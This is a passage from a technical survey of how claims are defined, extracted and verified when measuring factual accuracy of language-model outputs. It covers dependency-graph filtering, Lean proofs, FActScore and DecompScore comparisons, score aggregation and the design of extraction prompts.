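Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the method on problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and on word problems from FELM, a benchmark for factuality checkers. On MATH, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of filtered responses were coherently factual, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% of responses were. The older method, which ignores dependencies, missed its targets under the stricter definition.

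A simpler graph, in which each step depends on the one before, also had limited success on MATH. It kept fewer claims at most target levels because removing a step requires removing every later step.

Coherence made the filtered answers more useful. When GPT completed partial solutions from the new filter, set to a 95% target, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. With partial solutions from the older filter, it fell only to 26%. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether filtered answers contained an error. On problems where the two filters' outputs differed, it misjudged 19% of the new filter's answers and 37% of the older filter's.

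However, many filtered answers stop before the end. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free answers included a correct final answer, the same share as with the older method. In one example, the task was to find the smallest x for which the expression under a square root isn't negative. The filter kept the steps leading to (2x − 11)(5) ≥ 0 but removed the correct answer, 11/2. A partial solution like this may suit a user who wants a reliable start, but it doesn't help someone who needs only the number.

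The FELM results were close to the targets but slightly off in places. Annotators judged only individual claims on this dataset, on the assumption that the graphs were correct, so errors in the graphs could explain the difference. The simple chain of steps did better here than on MATH, which suggests that solutions to word problems are mostly linear. The older method again missed every target.

### How accurate are dependency graphs made by prompting?

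Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared the first ten graphs from each of two models with graphs they had drawn by hand. GPT-4o's graphs differed from the hand-drawn ones by an average of 1.8 edits, and all ten met the requirements of the method. Llama-3.1-70B's graphs differed by an average of 10.7 edits, and only four of the ten met the requirements. Llama also sometimes produced a cycle, in which a claim indirectly relied on itself.

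Ten graphs per model is a small sample, and GPT-4o struggled with longer solutions. Graphs also don't suit every text. When the researchers tried to make them for FActScore's biographies, the results were nonsensical because most facts about a person's life don't follow from one another.

Later work uses newer models and larger samples but measures agreement instead of accuracy. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) prompts a model to find the smallest set of earlier steps from which each step follows. This produces a graph whose arrows connect each step to the earlier steps it depends on. The paper compares the arrows that DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash produced for the same MATH solutions. The average F1 for each pair of models was between 0.92 and 0.95, where 1 means identical graphs. The result therefore no longer depends much on the choice of model,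 but the models could still be making the same mistakes.

A second result from the same researchers is indirect evidence that the graphs are sensible. They removed every step that didn't lead to the answer according to the graph, then had the model answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Most of the removed steps were evidently unnecessary, although a model can sometimes fill in a missing step by itself.

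They also avoid much of the splitting problem by defining the unit before the model answers. The prompt requires numbered steps, each of which must be a meaningful subgoal, not just a sentence. This makes a claim much larger than one of FacTool's calculations. They use a second prompt to group free-form answers into steps.

A checker that knows the dependencies between steps still has to find the wrong step, which remains difficult for models. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on PRMBench, a benchmark of reasoning that contains errors. The models correctly identified the first wrong step in 58% to 67% of cases. Giving them the right answer to the problem made no consistent difference. All four models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest models of 2026 may well do better.

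Ling and colleagues' own method, CRAFT, looks for errors by comparing five solutions to the same problem. It prompts a model to turn each solution into a graph, then merges the graphs, keeping steps and links that appear in several solutions and tending to drop rare ones. It then generates a new solution that follows the merged graph. CRAFT improved the accuracy of final answers on both logical and mathematical benchmarks. But like FacTool's majority vote on code, it can't remove a mistake that most of the solutions share, such as charging Kylar $5 for every glass. Rubin-Toles and colleagues' risk scores have the same weakness, though their labelled examples show how often it matters.

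Research papers are harder still, because an argument may rely on an unnumbered equation or an assumption made pages earlier. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes a prompt for mapping such arguments but hasn't yet tested it. Park defines a unit by its context as well as its formula, so the same equation can count as two different claims if it is an assumption in one part of a proof and a result in another. Park also distinguishes between a step that needs two earlier results together and a step for which either result is enough, a difference that simple arrows don't show. This matters for filtering, because removing one of two alternatives shouldn't remove the step.

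### Machine-checked proof

In a formal language such as Lean, these ambiguities largely disappear. The author has to state every definition and assumption in a fixed syntax, and a program checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. Here is the glasses problem in Lean:

```lean
def bill (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  5 * ((n + 1) / 2) + 3 * (n / 2)

example : bill 5364765 = 21459061 := rfl
```

The first two lines define the bill for n glasses. Division of whole numbers rounds down in Lean, so (n + 1) / 2 is the number of glasses at full price and n / 2 is the number at a discount. The last line is the claim that 5,364,765 glasses cost $21,459,061, and `rfl` makes Lean check this by calculation. If the last line used ChatGPT's answer, 26,823,825, Lean would reject it.

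FacTool's Python tests are just as exact, but each contains only a calculation, unconnected to Kylar's bill. The Lean claim is about the bill, so it can't pass merely because some multiplication is correct. Checking the Lean claim also doesn't require a prompt that defines where the claim begins and ends, or whether "=" allows rounding.

Dependencies are also easier to find, because software can read them from the proof, but they still need some interpretation. Park cites earlier work on two other proof systems, Coq and Mizar, which had to separate the facts a proof logically needs from those the software needs only to process the text.

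Lean can't check whether a definition matches the original problem. If the author had defined the bill as `5 * n`, Lean would have confirmed that Kylar owes $26,823,825. The mistake in step 3 would then be in the translation from English, and only someone who compared the definition with the question could find it. Lean Blueprint, a tool that Park describes, makes this comparison easier by linking statements in a written proof to the corresponding Lean code.

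## What goes wrong when claim definitions differ?

Chern and colleagues say they put the definition of a claim in a prompt because claim definitions are inconsistent. They write that this inconsistency holds back both the evaluation of summaries and the detection of factual errors, but they don't measure the harm. Other researchers have measured parts of the harm, which is serious in some uses and slight in others.

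### Training data with conflicting labels

Before researchers could prompt a model to find claims, they usually trained a classifier on human-labelled sentences. A classifier learns whatever its annotators meant by "claim", so it may fail on text that other annotators labelled. Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017), in *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, tested this on six collections of labelled text.

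The collections come from argument mining, the automatic analysis of arguments. In that field a claim is the statement that a writer argues for, such as "The death penalty should be abandoned everywhere." A fact-checker would discard this as an opinion, so the two fields use the same word for rather different things. Even within argument mining, the share of sentences that contain a claim varies widely:

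| Collection | Sentences | Share with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts and user comments | 3,899 | 5.4% |
| LiveJournal comments | 8,946 | 7.9% |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 9,140 | 12.5% |
| Mixed genres, including editorials and court summaries | 2,842 | 19.8% |
| Microtexts (very short arguments) | 449 | 24.9% |
| Student essays | 7,116 | 29.6% |

One of the researchers read 50 claims from each collection. About half of those in the microtexts contained the word "should", and many in the student essays began with phrases such as "In my opinion". The LiveJournal collection used a loose definition of a claim, as a subjective statement that needs a justification, and its labelled claims included the single word "Bastard." and a recipe for a casserole.

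Daxenberger and colleagues then trained classifiers to decide whether a sentence contains a claim. In the in-domain tests, they trained a classifier on part of a collection and tested it on the rest. In the cross-domain tests, they trained it on one whole collection and tested it on another. The table gives averages over all the collections for two classifiers, a logistic regression with hand-designed features and a convolutional neural network. Claim F1 measures how well a classifier finds the claims, and macro F1 is the average of claim F1 and the F1 for the other sentences.

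| Classifier | Macro F1, in-domain | Macro F1, cross-domain | Claim F1, in-domain | Claim F1, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.1 | 56.2 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
| Neural network | 66.4 | 55.0 | 42.3 | 17.9 |
| Random guessing | 50.4 | 49.9 | 23.9 | 23.6 |

In the cross-domain tests, the neural network was worse than random guessing at finding claims. After training on the blog posts and user comments, where claims are rarest, it labeled no sentences as claims in three of the other five collections.

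The collections differ in genre as well as in definition, so either could explain the drop. The LiveJournal comments and the Wikipedia talk pages allow a partial check, because the same researchers labelled both under one scheme. A neural network trained on the LiveJournal comments reached a claim F1 of 28.9 on the talk pages, the same score as one trained on the talk pages themselves. But on the LiveJournal comments, F1 fell from 25.6 to 15.4 when the network was trained on the talk pages instead. A shared definition seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that a classifier will transfer.

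Daxenberger and colleagues conclude that in these collections "the essence of a claim is not much more than a few lexical clues". On the microtexts, a rule that labels every sentence containing "should" as a claim had a macro F1 of 76.1, compared with 79.8 for the best trained classifier. They call for a notion of a claim that is more consistent across domains.

FacTool avoids the training problem because it prompts a model with written definitions, which requires no labelled data. Today's models would also do far better on the 2017 test than these classifiers did, but no model can determine which of several conflicting definitions the annotators used. Even when the definitions are written down, scores based on different definitions aren't comparable.

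### The same biographies with different scores

Wanner and colleagues tested how much the extraction method affects a score. They extracted claims in seven ways from the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore, in which 12 language models each described 500 people. They used the same model and the same evidence to check the claims each time.

Six of the seven methods prompt a language model. Two use FActScore's prompt, one with fewer worked examples. Two use prompts from other researchers, including one made for WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources. One adds a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and one is Wanner and colleagues' own. The seventh method, PredPatt, is a program that splits a sentence according to its grammar. A language model then turns the fragments into full sentences.

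Their own prompt draws on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that the simplest facts are properties of single things or relations between things. Each claim in its worked examples therefore states one property of one thing or a relation between two.

| Extraction method | Claims per biography | FActScore, average of 12 models | FActScore, GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |
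| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 34.9% | 56.1% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% | 54.9% |

PredPatt's score is low mainly because it misreads sentences. From a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and it turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". The source sentences supported only 86% of PredPatt's claims, compared with at least 93.9% for the other methods.

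The six prompts produce scores that differ by only 2.3 percentage points on average, but that is enough to mislead someone who compares figures from different papers, since GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT under these prompts was between 2.6 and 4.0 points. If one team scored GPT-4 with Wanner and colleagues' prompt and got 51.1%, while another scored ChatGPT with FActScore's prompt and got 52.2%, ChatGPT would look more accurate, even though GPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT with each of the six prompts.

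Two methods can get similar scores even when they extract different claims. The WiCE prompt and Wanner and colleagues' prompt both give an average score of 33.0%, but the second extracts more than twice as many claims. Splitting a response into more claims changes factual precision only if the numbers of correct and incorrect claims grow by different proportions.

### DecompScore

A FActScore of 35% isn't better than one of 33% when the biographies are the same, so Wanner and colleagues needed another way to choose between extraction methods. Their DecompScore reuses FActScore's procedure but replaces Wikipedia with the sentence that each claim came from. For a method $d$ and a set of passages $Y$, let $A^d_y$ be the claims that $d$ extracts from passage $y$, and let $s_a$ be the source sentence of claim $a$:

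$$\text{DecompScore}(d) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \sum_{a \in A^d_y} \mathbb{1}[\,s_a \text{ supports } a\,]$$

The score is the average number of extracted claims per passage that the original text makes. A complete, finely split list scores well, and invented claims add nothing. Scores ranged from 20.0 for the WiCE prompt to 42.3 for Wanner and colleagues' own prompt, with FActScore's prompt at 31.7.

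Counting claims also gives repetitive lists higher scores. FActScore's prompt often produces a claim and then the same claim with a detail added, as in FacTool's list about Tomas Berdych, and every version that the sentence supports adds a point. Wanner and colleagues themselves criticise these overlapping claims because they make errors harder to locate. They recommend reading the claims as well as using DecompScore, and acknowledge that nobody knows the ideal value for a given passage.

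They read the lists of claims for two sentences and found that every method still missed something. One sentence stated that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California. No method extracted the bare claim that he died, and none split the date or the place into parts. It is doubtful that the methods should have done so, since "Alfred Hitchcock died in April" hardly needs to be checked separately.

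Wanner and colleagues used the same check to remove every claim that its source sentence didn't support, then recalculated FActScore. The six prompts' new averages ran from 35.6% to 38.0%, about as wide a range as before, which suggests that invented claims didn't cause the gap between prompts. The remaining differences probably come from how finely each prompt splits the text and which parts it covers.

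Occasional mistakes in applying a definition may matter less than the choice of definition. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims extracted from them. Eleven segments had a problem, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting the claims changed the scores of those segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. However, the review used only one definition, so it doesn't show how much a different definition would change the scores.

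### Scores from different tasks

Even with a single definition, a model that does well on one task may do badly on another. Song and colleagues used VeriScore to score 16 models' answers to six kinds of prompt, with 50 prompts of each kind. They compared the resulting model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The highest value, 0.82, was between history questions and "explain this simply" questions, which means that about 91% of model pairs were in the same order on both. Biographies and "explain this simply" questions had a value of 0.69. The lowest value, 0.39, was between biographies and ShareGPT, a set of prompts that users had shared from their own chats. About 30% of model pairs changed order between those two. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a small open model, had the highest score on the ShareGPT prompts, with 54.8 against GPT-4o's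 51.5, but on biographies it scored 30.0 against GPT-4o's 56.7.

These scores combine precision with a target number of claims, so answer length also affects them. But the claim definition stayed the same, so it can't explain the changes in rank. When a benchmark changes both the task and the definition, it is impossible to tell how much of a difference in scores comes from each.

HALOGEN changes the unit across its nine tasks. Summarisation, text simplification and biographies use short facts, while code uses package names and references use paper titles. In two tasks that ask for lists, each listed item is a unit. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether 7411 is a prime number, the unit is the answer. The last task asks about a supposed meeting between two people who never lived at the same time, and the whole response counts as a hallucination if it treats the meeting as real.

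Ravichander and colleagues report that even the best models hallucinate between 4% and 86% of facts, depending on the domain. For GPT-4, the 4% is a share of imported packages and the 86% is a share of yes-or-no answers. GPT-4's average over the six tasks that call for an answer is 29%, and nearly half of that comes from the yes-or-no task. RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model, had a rate of only 39% on that task. The correct answer is always "yes" for the questions about primes and always "no" for the other two sets of questions, so a model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" may matter as much as its knowledge.

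Ravichander and colleagues also ranked the 14 models by utility score on each task and correlated the rankings. The rankings for summarisation and simplification agreed closely. The ranking on biographies correlated positively with the others but didn't predict them reliably. They conclude that a benchmark needs several domains. That seems right, but differences in the unit being checked may account for some of the disagreement. Summarisation and simplification are similar tasks, but they also share an extraction prompt and a checker. On code, all 14 models had utility scores between 0.91 and 0.96, so tiny differences decided the ranking. Judging whole programs instead of package names would surely have spread the models out more.

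### How FacTool combines its four tasks

Chern and colleagues had to combine different kinds of claim when they used FacTool to compare five chatbots. They gave each chatbot 30 general-knowledge questions and ten prompts for each of the other three tasks. Answers to the general-knowledge questions contain far more claims than the rest, so putting all the claims together would have let those questions dominate. They instead calculated the accuracy for each task and weighted it by the number of prompts:

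$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \tfrac{3}{6}\,a_{\text{QA}} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,a_{\text{code}} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,a_{\text{math}} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,a_{\text{science}}$$

GPT-4 had the highest weighted accuracy, 75.60%, but only 26 of its 60 responses (43.33%) were free of errors. The order of Claude-v1 and Bard also depends on the measure. Claude-v1 had higher weighted accuracy, 63.95% to Bard's 61.15%, but fewer error-free responses, 16 to Bard's 20.

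The weights reflect a judgement that general-knowledge questions are the most common use of a chatbot. That was reasonable for a general comparison in 2023, but a programmer choosing a chatbot would want to give the code results much more weight. Chern and colleagues also chart the accuracy for each task separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

### One response with several scores

The same choice arises within a single response. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain how home batteries work, write a program that estimates the savings from one, and calculate the cost of installing one. The explanation contains 20 claims, of which 18 are correct. The program is wrong. The cost estimate contains four calculations, all correct.

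Pooling all the claims gives 22 correct out of 25, or 88%. Averaging the three parts gives (90% + 0% + 100%) / 3, or 63%. If the explanation counts three times as much as each of the other parts, similar to FacTool's weighting, the result is 74%. If every claim has to be correct, the response scores zero.

Changing a claim definition moves these figures by different amounts. The table adds two variations. In the first, a new extractor splits each claim in the explanation into two. Each of the two wrong claims has one correct half, so 38 of the 40 resulting claims are correct. In the second, the checker judges the program by whether its imported packages exist, as HALOGEN does, and all five do.

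| Way of combining | Original definitions | Explanation split more finely | Program judged by its imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims pooled | 88% | 93% | 93% |
| Average of the three parts | 63% | 65% | 97% |
| Average, explanation counted three times | 74% | 77% | 94% |
| Everything must be right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The response is the same in every column, and its program does not work. Pooling gives the broken program the same weight as one detail of the explanation, while the plain average gives it the same weight as the entire explanation. Neither weight reflects a decision about how much the program matters to the user.

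Averaging by task keeps differences in the number of claims from skewing a score, but it doesn't help when the definition of a claim leaves out the error, as the third column shows. The strict rule gives the most consistent scores here, but it would also fail to catch the broken program if the explanation had no errors and the checker looked only at imports.

Reporting the results separately, as 18 of 20 statements, 0 of 1 programs and 4 of 4 calculations, would be more informative. To publish a single hallucination rate for a chatbot that writes prose, code and arithmetic, a company has to choose how to define a claim for each type of output and how to combine the results. Readers need to know both choices to interpret the rate.

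### How splitting affects verdicts

The battery example assumes that every verdict is correct. In practice, the checker makes mistakes, and using smaller claims can make them more or less frequent.

If a claim is too large, the checker may accept it on partial evidence. Magomere and colleagues repeatedly found this error in their own system, in statements that the extractor had left whole. If claims are too small, the checker has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct claims, and its errors are independent. It would reject a correct sentence 2% of the time if it judged the sentence whole, but $1 - 0.98^4$, or about 8%, of the time if it judged four parts separately and required all of them to pass.

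*MiniCheck* (2024) introduces a small, inexpensive model for checking sentences against documents and a benchmark that combines ten existing datasets. It also directly compares two definitions of a claim. Several checkers first judged whole sentences. The researchers then split each sentence into atomic facts, usually two to four, and counted the sentence as supported only if every fact was.

Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) by 0.3 points to 75.6%. For the seven specialised checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting also raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the benchmark from $107 to $212. *MiniCheck* therefore advises against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy.

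The test covers only some uses of claim extraction. The checkers received the relevant documents, so they didn't have to search for evidence, and *MiniCheck* acknowledges that splitting may still be necessary for searching. The test also doesn't measure how much splitting helps to locate errors. For example, one summary in the benchmark says that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview it summarises, the expert disagrees only about labour problems. Checking the sentence's four facts separately shows that the error is in the part about weather, which a single verdict on the whole sentence can't show.

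*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu et al., 2025) examines why some researchers find that splitting text into claims helps and others don't. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri et al., 2026), Hu et al. identify several factors that determine whether it helps, including how the splitting is defined and how evidence is matched to each part. *CREDENCE* cites Hu et al. as warning that splitting text too finely can sometimes introduce errors.

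### Evidence for each part of a rumour

Akhter and colleagues studied evidence matching using rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news. They used FActScore's method to split 399 complex rumours into 1,169 parts and corrected the results by hand. Annotators then labelled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label.

Next, Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The researchers left out rumours that nobody had resolved. They varied what the model saw besides the rumour itself:

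| What the model received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| No parts, all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with their correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with their correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting helped most, by 0.0625, when each part came with its own evidence and its correct label. In the last row, splitting with matched evidence but no labels did slightly worse than not splitting. Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting needs both closely matched evidence and reliable verdicts on the parts.

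In practice, a checker has to predict the labels for the parts. When Qwen3-14B did this, it scored 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These two figures seem to come from only about a fifth of the data, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table, but the gap between them is large. Wrong labels apparently lowered the score much more when the model couldn't see which evidence belonged to which part.

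Two other datasets have no labels or matched evidence for the parts of a claim, so the researchers could test only the repeated-evidence version on them. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and gives several sources for each claim, splitting claims lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, where each claim has a single source, the drop was 0.011 and not statistically significant.

FacTool comes closer to the matched arrangement because it searches the web for each claim separately, but a search engine chooses the evidence instead of a careful annotator. The goals also differ, since Akhter and colleagues split a rumour into parts to reach one verdict on the whole, while factual precision requires a verdict on each part. Splitting could therefore make the overall verdict worse and still be the only way to measure how much of a response is right.

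Some experimental evidence also supports Magomere and colleagues' view that the right claim size depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers, including a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model, don't perform best on claims of the size that a given extraction prompt produces. The researchers trained a small model with reinforcement learning to decide how far to split each statement for a particular checker. This improves the match between extractor and checker but makes scores harder to compare, because changing the checker also changes what counts as a claim.

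### Do different definitions still give similar rankings?

The variety of definitions may matter little if they all rank responses in roughly the same order. The comparison in TriQua's paper offers some support for this. With the main model in that test, scores from three quite different definitions each correlated with human scores at about 0.88 to 0.89.

The appendix to Wanner and colleagues' paper supports the reply more strongly. The 12 language models form 66 pairs. Switching from the WiCE prompt to Wanner and colleagues' own more than doubles the number of claims, but only two pairs change order. Switching from FActScore's prompt to PredPatt lowers the average score by 11 points but reverses only three pairs. One of those reversals is notable, though, because it puts ChatGPT ahead of GPT-4.

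The TriQua result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human scores use only FActScore's definition of a claim. A method with a better definition could score worse because its definition differs from FActScore's. A fairer test would have people score the same biographies under several definitions.

High correlations with the same human scores also don't guarantee that the methods agree with one another. If two methods each have a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, the correlation between the two can be as low as $2 \times 0.88^2 - 1$, or about 0.55. The actual figure is probably much higher, since the methods used the same texts and the same evidence. Biographies also make agreement easier, because models are far more accurate about some people than about others, and a mostly invented biography should score badly under any sensible definition.

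All of this evidence concerns prose. For code, the verdict can reverse depending on whether packages or whole programs are checked, as it did for the two programs that test an HTTP status code. When one definition covers the error and the other doesn't, there is no reason to expect the rankings to agree.

Similar rankings also don't help anyone who needs the score itself. Suppose a publisher will use a model only if at least half the claims in its biographies are supported. ChatGPT would qualify with FActScore's prompt, where its biographies score 52.2%, but not with Wanner and colleagues' prompt, where the same biographies score 48.2%. It ranks second of the 12 models with both prompts.

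## How does a prompt turn a written definition into a list of claims?

An extraction prompt contains a claim definition, rules for wording the claims, an output format and usually some worked examples. The response goes into the same message, and the model returns a list of claims. Chern and colleagues published FacTool's extraction prompts in full, so readers can see what each part does and what it leaves unspecified.

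### The parts of FacTool's prompts

The question-answering prompt has six parts:

1. A definition: a claim asserts something as true or false, and people can verify it.
2. An instruction to extract every claim stated in the text.
3. A rule on pronouns and similar expressions, which ChatGPT must replace with what they refer to.
4. A limit on length: each claim must have fewer than 15 words and make sense on its own.
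5. An output format: a list in which each entry has one field, "claim". Capital letters forbid anything else, and the reply must begin with an opening square bracket.
6. Two in-context examples, the news items about Tomas Berdych and Tinder.

These parts cover the usual criteria for a claim unevenly. "Every" is the only instruction to extract all the claims, and "stated" is the only safeguard against invented ones. Only the condition that people can verify a claim rules out opinions. The prompt doesn't mention atomicity, although Chern and colleagues define the unit as a single atomic fact. ChatGPT therefore has to infer how finely to split the text from the word limit and the examples.

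The examples don't always follow the rules. "Tinder said it had improved its feature" isn't self-contained, because it doesn't identify the feature. The examples also never show ChatGPT leaving out an opinion or a piece of advice. The statement closest to an opinion, that Tinder users can "easily" see more photos, appears in the list of claims.

The other two prompts have the same basic structure but need fewer rules:

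| Part | Question answering | Arithmetic | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ChatGPT reads | The answer | The problem and the solution | The literature review |
| Unit | A statement that people can verify | A calculation between known real numbers, with its answer | A paper, with its title, authors and year |
| Completeness | Every claim | All calculations | All papers |
| Exclusions | None stated | Calculations with variables; units such as $ | None stated |
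| Pronouns | Replace them | No rule | No rule |
| Length | Under 15 words | No rule | No rule |
| Fields in each entry | One | Two | Three |
| Examples | Two | Two | None |

The word "claim" appears only in the question-answering prompt. The others refer to "math calculations" and "papers", which are easier to recognise. A paper has a title, authors and a year, so the citation prompt can omit examples and a rule on size. One example in the arithmetic prompt is a calculation of a circle's area. Following the rule on variables, its list includes π × 5² but not the formula πr².

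Code needs no extraction prompt, because markers already set off each code block.

### What prompting is meant to save

Chern and colleagues expect prompting to reduce the cost of labelling data and training a model, and expect other researchers to reuse the definitions. A classifier trained on labelled student essays, like those in Daxenberger and colleagues' comparison, couldn't extract citations from a literature review. FacTool extracts them with a few sentences of instructions and an output template.

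The researchers saved work in the same way when they built their test data. ChatGPT extracted 233 claims from 50 answers, as well as the calculations from the mathematical solutions, so the researchers only had to label each one as true or false.

A prompt can also work for a new subject with few changes. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) uses one to find the main claims in collections of tweets. The versions for tweets about the football World Cup and for political tweets differ mainly in their examples.

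Changing the definition in a prompt can change which statements count as claims. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The company's revenue rose 8% last year, and its shares look cheap." *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, excludes opinions and predictions, so its extractor should return only the rise in revenue. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) includes opinions and predictions, so both halves count. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* looks for statements that make a point and treats events as evidence for claims rather than as claims. Under that definition, the remark about the shares would count, and the rise in revenue would probably count only if the writer was using it to make a point.

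Two medical prompts give the extractor different instructions because they serve different purposes. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) checks clinical answers against medical sources, which can't confirm anything about a particular patient. If an answer applies a general medical fact to the patient, the extractor has to restate the fact in general form. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) extracts claims from a patient's own notes, where the date matters, so the extractor adds a date to every claim.

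### Split, keep together or copy

Three other prompts from 2026 give conflicting instructions about how to divide and word a claim.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) study when a model should use a tool such as web search. To score the model's answers, they have GPT-4o extract the claims using four short rules. They define a claim as an assertion that could be true or false, and instruct GPT-4o to split compound sentences into atomic claims, add nothing new, and "prefer recall over precision". The last rule means that GPT-4o should include doubtful statements rather than risk missing a claim.

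With that preference, a vague statement that a stricter extractor would have left out will often lower the score, because their checker marks any claim it is uncertain about as incorrect.

Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, evaluate systems that retrieve documents before answering. They want claims that are "granular but not over-segmented". If the same subject and verb apply to several objects, the extractor should list the objects in one claim. They also state two conditions for the list. For an answer $\mathcal{X}$ split into units $x_1, \dots, x_l$:

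$$x_i \cap x_j = \emptyset \;\text{ for all } i \neq j, \qquad \bigcup_i x_i = \mathcal{X}$$

The first condition requires that no two units share information, and the second requires that the units together contain everything in the answer. FacTool's claims about Berdych overlap, so they violate the first condition.

One of their worked examples is an answer about blood tests for prostate cancer. It says that two tests were more accurate predictors and that they improved the accuracy of certain models. The extracted list has one claim for each finding, and each claim names both tests. Splitting by test as well would have produced four claims.

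Oukelmoun and colleagues instead require copying, so that the extractor can't silently correct an error. Their prompt tells the model to copy claims "into standalone sentences exactly as stated". A sentence such as "She won a second prize in 1911" can't meet both requirements, because the extractor has to replace "she" with "Marie Curie" for the sentence to make sense on its own. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that unresolved pronouns are the main bottleneck in their system and lead to false contradictions.

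There are at least two ways to handle this conflict. *FactReasoner* (2025) tells the extractor to keep the original wording where possible but replace pronouns with nouns. *When Rubrics Fail* asks for two versions of each claim, a self-contained rewrite and the exact words it came from. The second solution seems better, because the checker can search with the rewrite while a reviewer compares it with the original. Software can also confirm that the quoted words occur in the response, but it can't detect whether the rewrite distorts them, for example by turning "may cause" into "causes". *When Rubrics Fail* therefore tells the extractor to preserve every hedge and number.

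Exact wording matters less in some uses. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), which extracts claims to analyze coverage, asks the model to write them in its own words. It also asks for about 8 to 15 claims per response, and at most 20. Oukelmoun and colleagues allow no more than 10. Limits like these change the granularity or the coverage. A typical FActScore biography has about 35 facts, so an extractor limited to 10 claims would have to merge or drop most of them.

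### One sentence about Marie Curie

Take the sentence "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry." Following the rule to split, an extractor returns two claims:

1. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics.
2. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

Following the rule to keep related information together, it returns one:

1. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

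Both lists are accurate and complete. The difference affects the score only when part of the sentence is wrong. Suppose the chatbot had written "physics and medicine". The table gives the factual precision of that sentence under four rules, applied by hand:

| Rule | Claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Prize in physics; prize in medicine | 50% |
| Keep together | Prizes in physics and medicine | 0% |
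| Copy exactly | Prizes in physics and medicine | 0% |
| Overlap, as in FacTool's examples | Won Nobel Prizes; prize in physics; prize in medicine | 67% |

Splitting a list of prizes into separate claims shows which prize is wrong, but it also lets long lists dominate the score. A sentence that names ten cities would count ten times as much as a sentence that states the answer's main point. Keeping the items together as one claim prevents this.

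A model might not apply the rules this way. Strictly speaking, the Curie sentence isn't compound, because it has only one subject and one verb. Someone who read Wu and colleagues' rule literally could leave it whole, though their request for atomic claims and their preference for recall both suggest splitting it. *CREDENCE* uses a prompt that tells the model to turn "A and B" into two claims, but its software check for unsplit claims is designed to ignore joined nouns such as "Paris and Berlin", so either list about Curie would pass.

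An example in the prompt can settle cases that a grammatical rule leaves unclear. The prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives "The update adds live translation and battery improvements" as an example of a sentence with two claims. The Curie sentence has the same structure, so a model given this prompt would probably split it too.

The examples in a prompt can also lead the model to leave out claims that need checking. The prompt in *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tells the model to follow the atomicity and coverage of its examples, and the first two are labelled "low" for both. One of these is the sentence about Charles Babbage that Wanner and colleagues also use. The example output is "Charles Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher", which omits the two false details, that he was French and a food critic. Factual precision calculated from that list would be 100%, even though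 the original sentence contains two errors.

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* objects more generally that a fixed set of examples imposes one level of detail on every input, which may not suit text much denser or sparser than the examples.

### What the model reads

The extractor can receive one sentence, a longer passage or the whole response. FacTool sends the whole response so that ChatGPT has the context to resolve pronouns, but a model given a long response all at once may skip parts of it. Sending each sentence separately makes skipping less likely but removes the surrounding context, which left some pronouns unresolved in FActScore.

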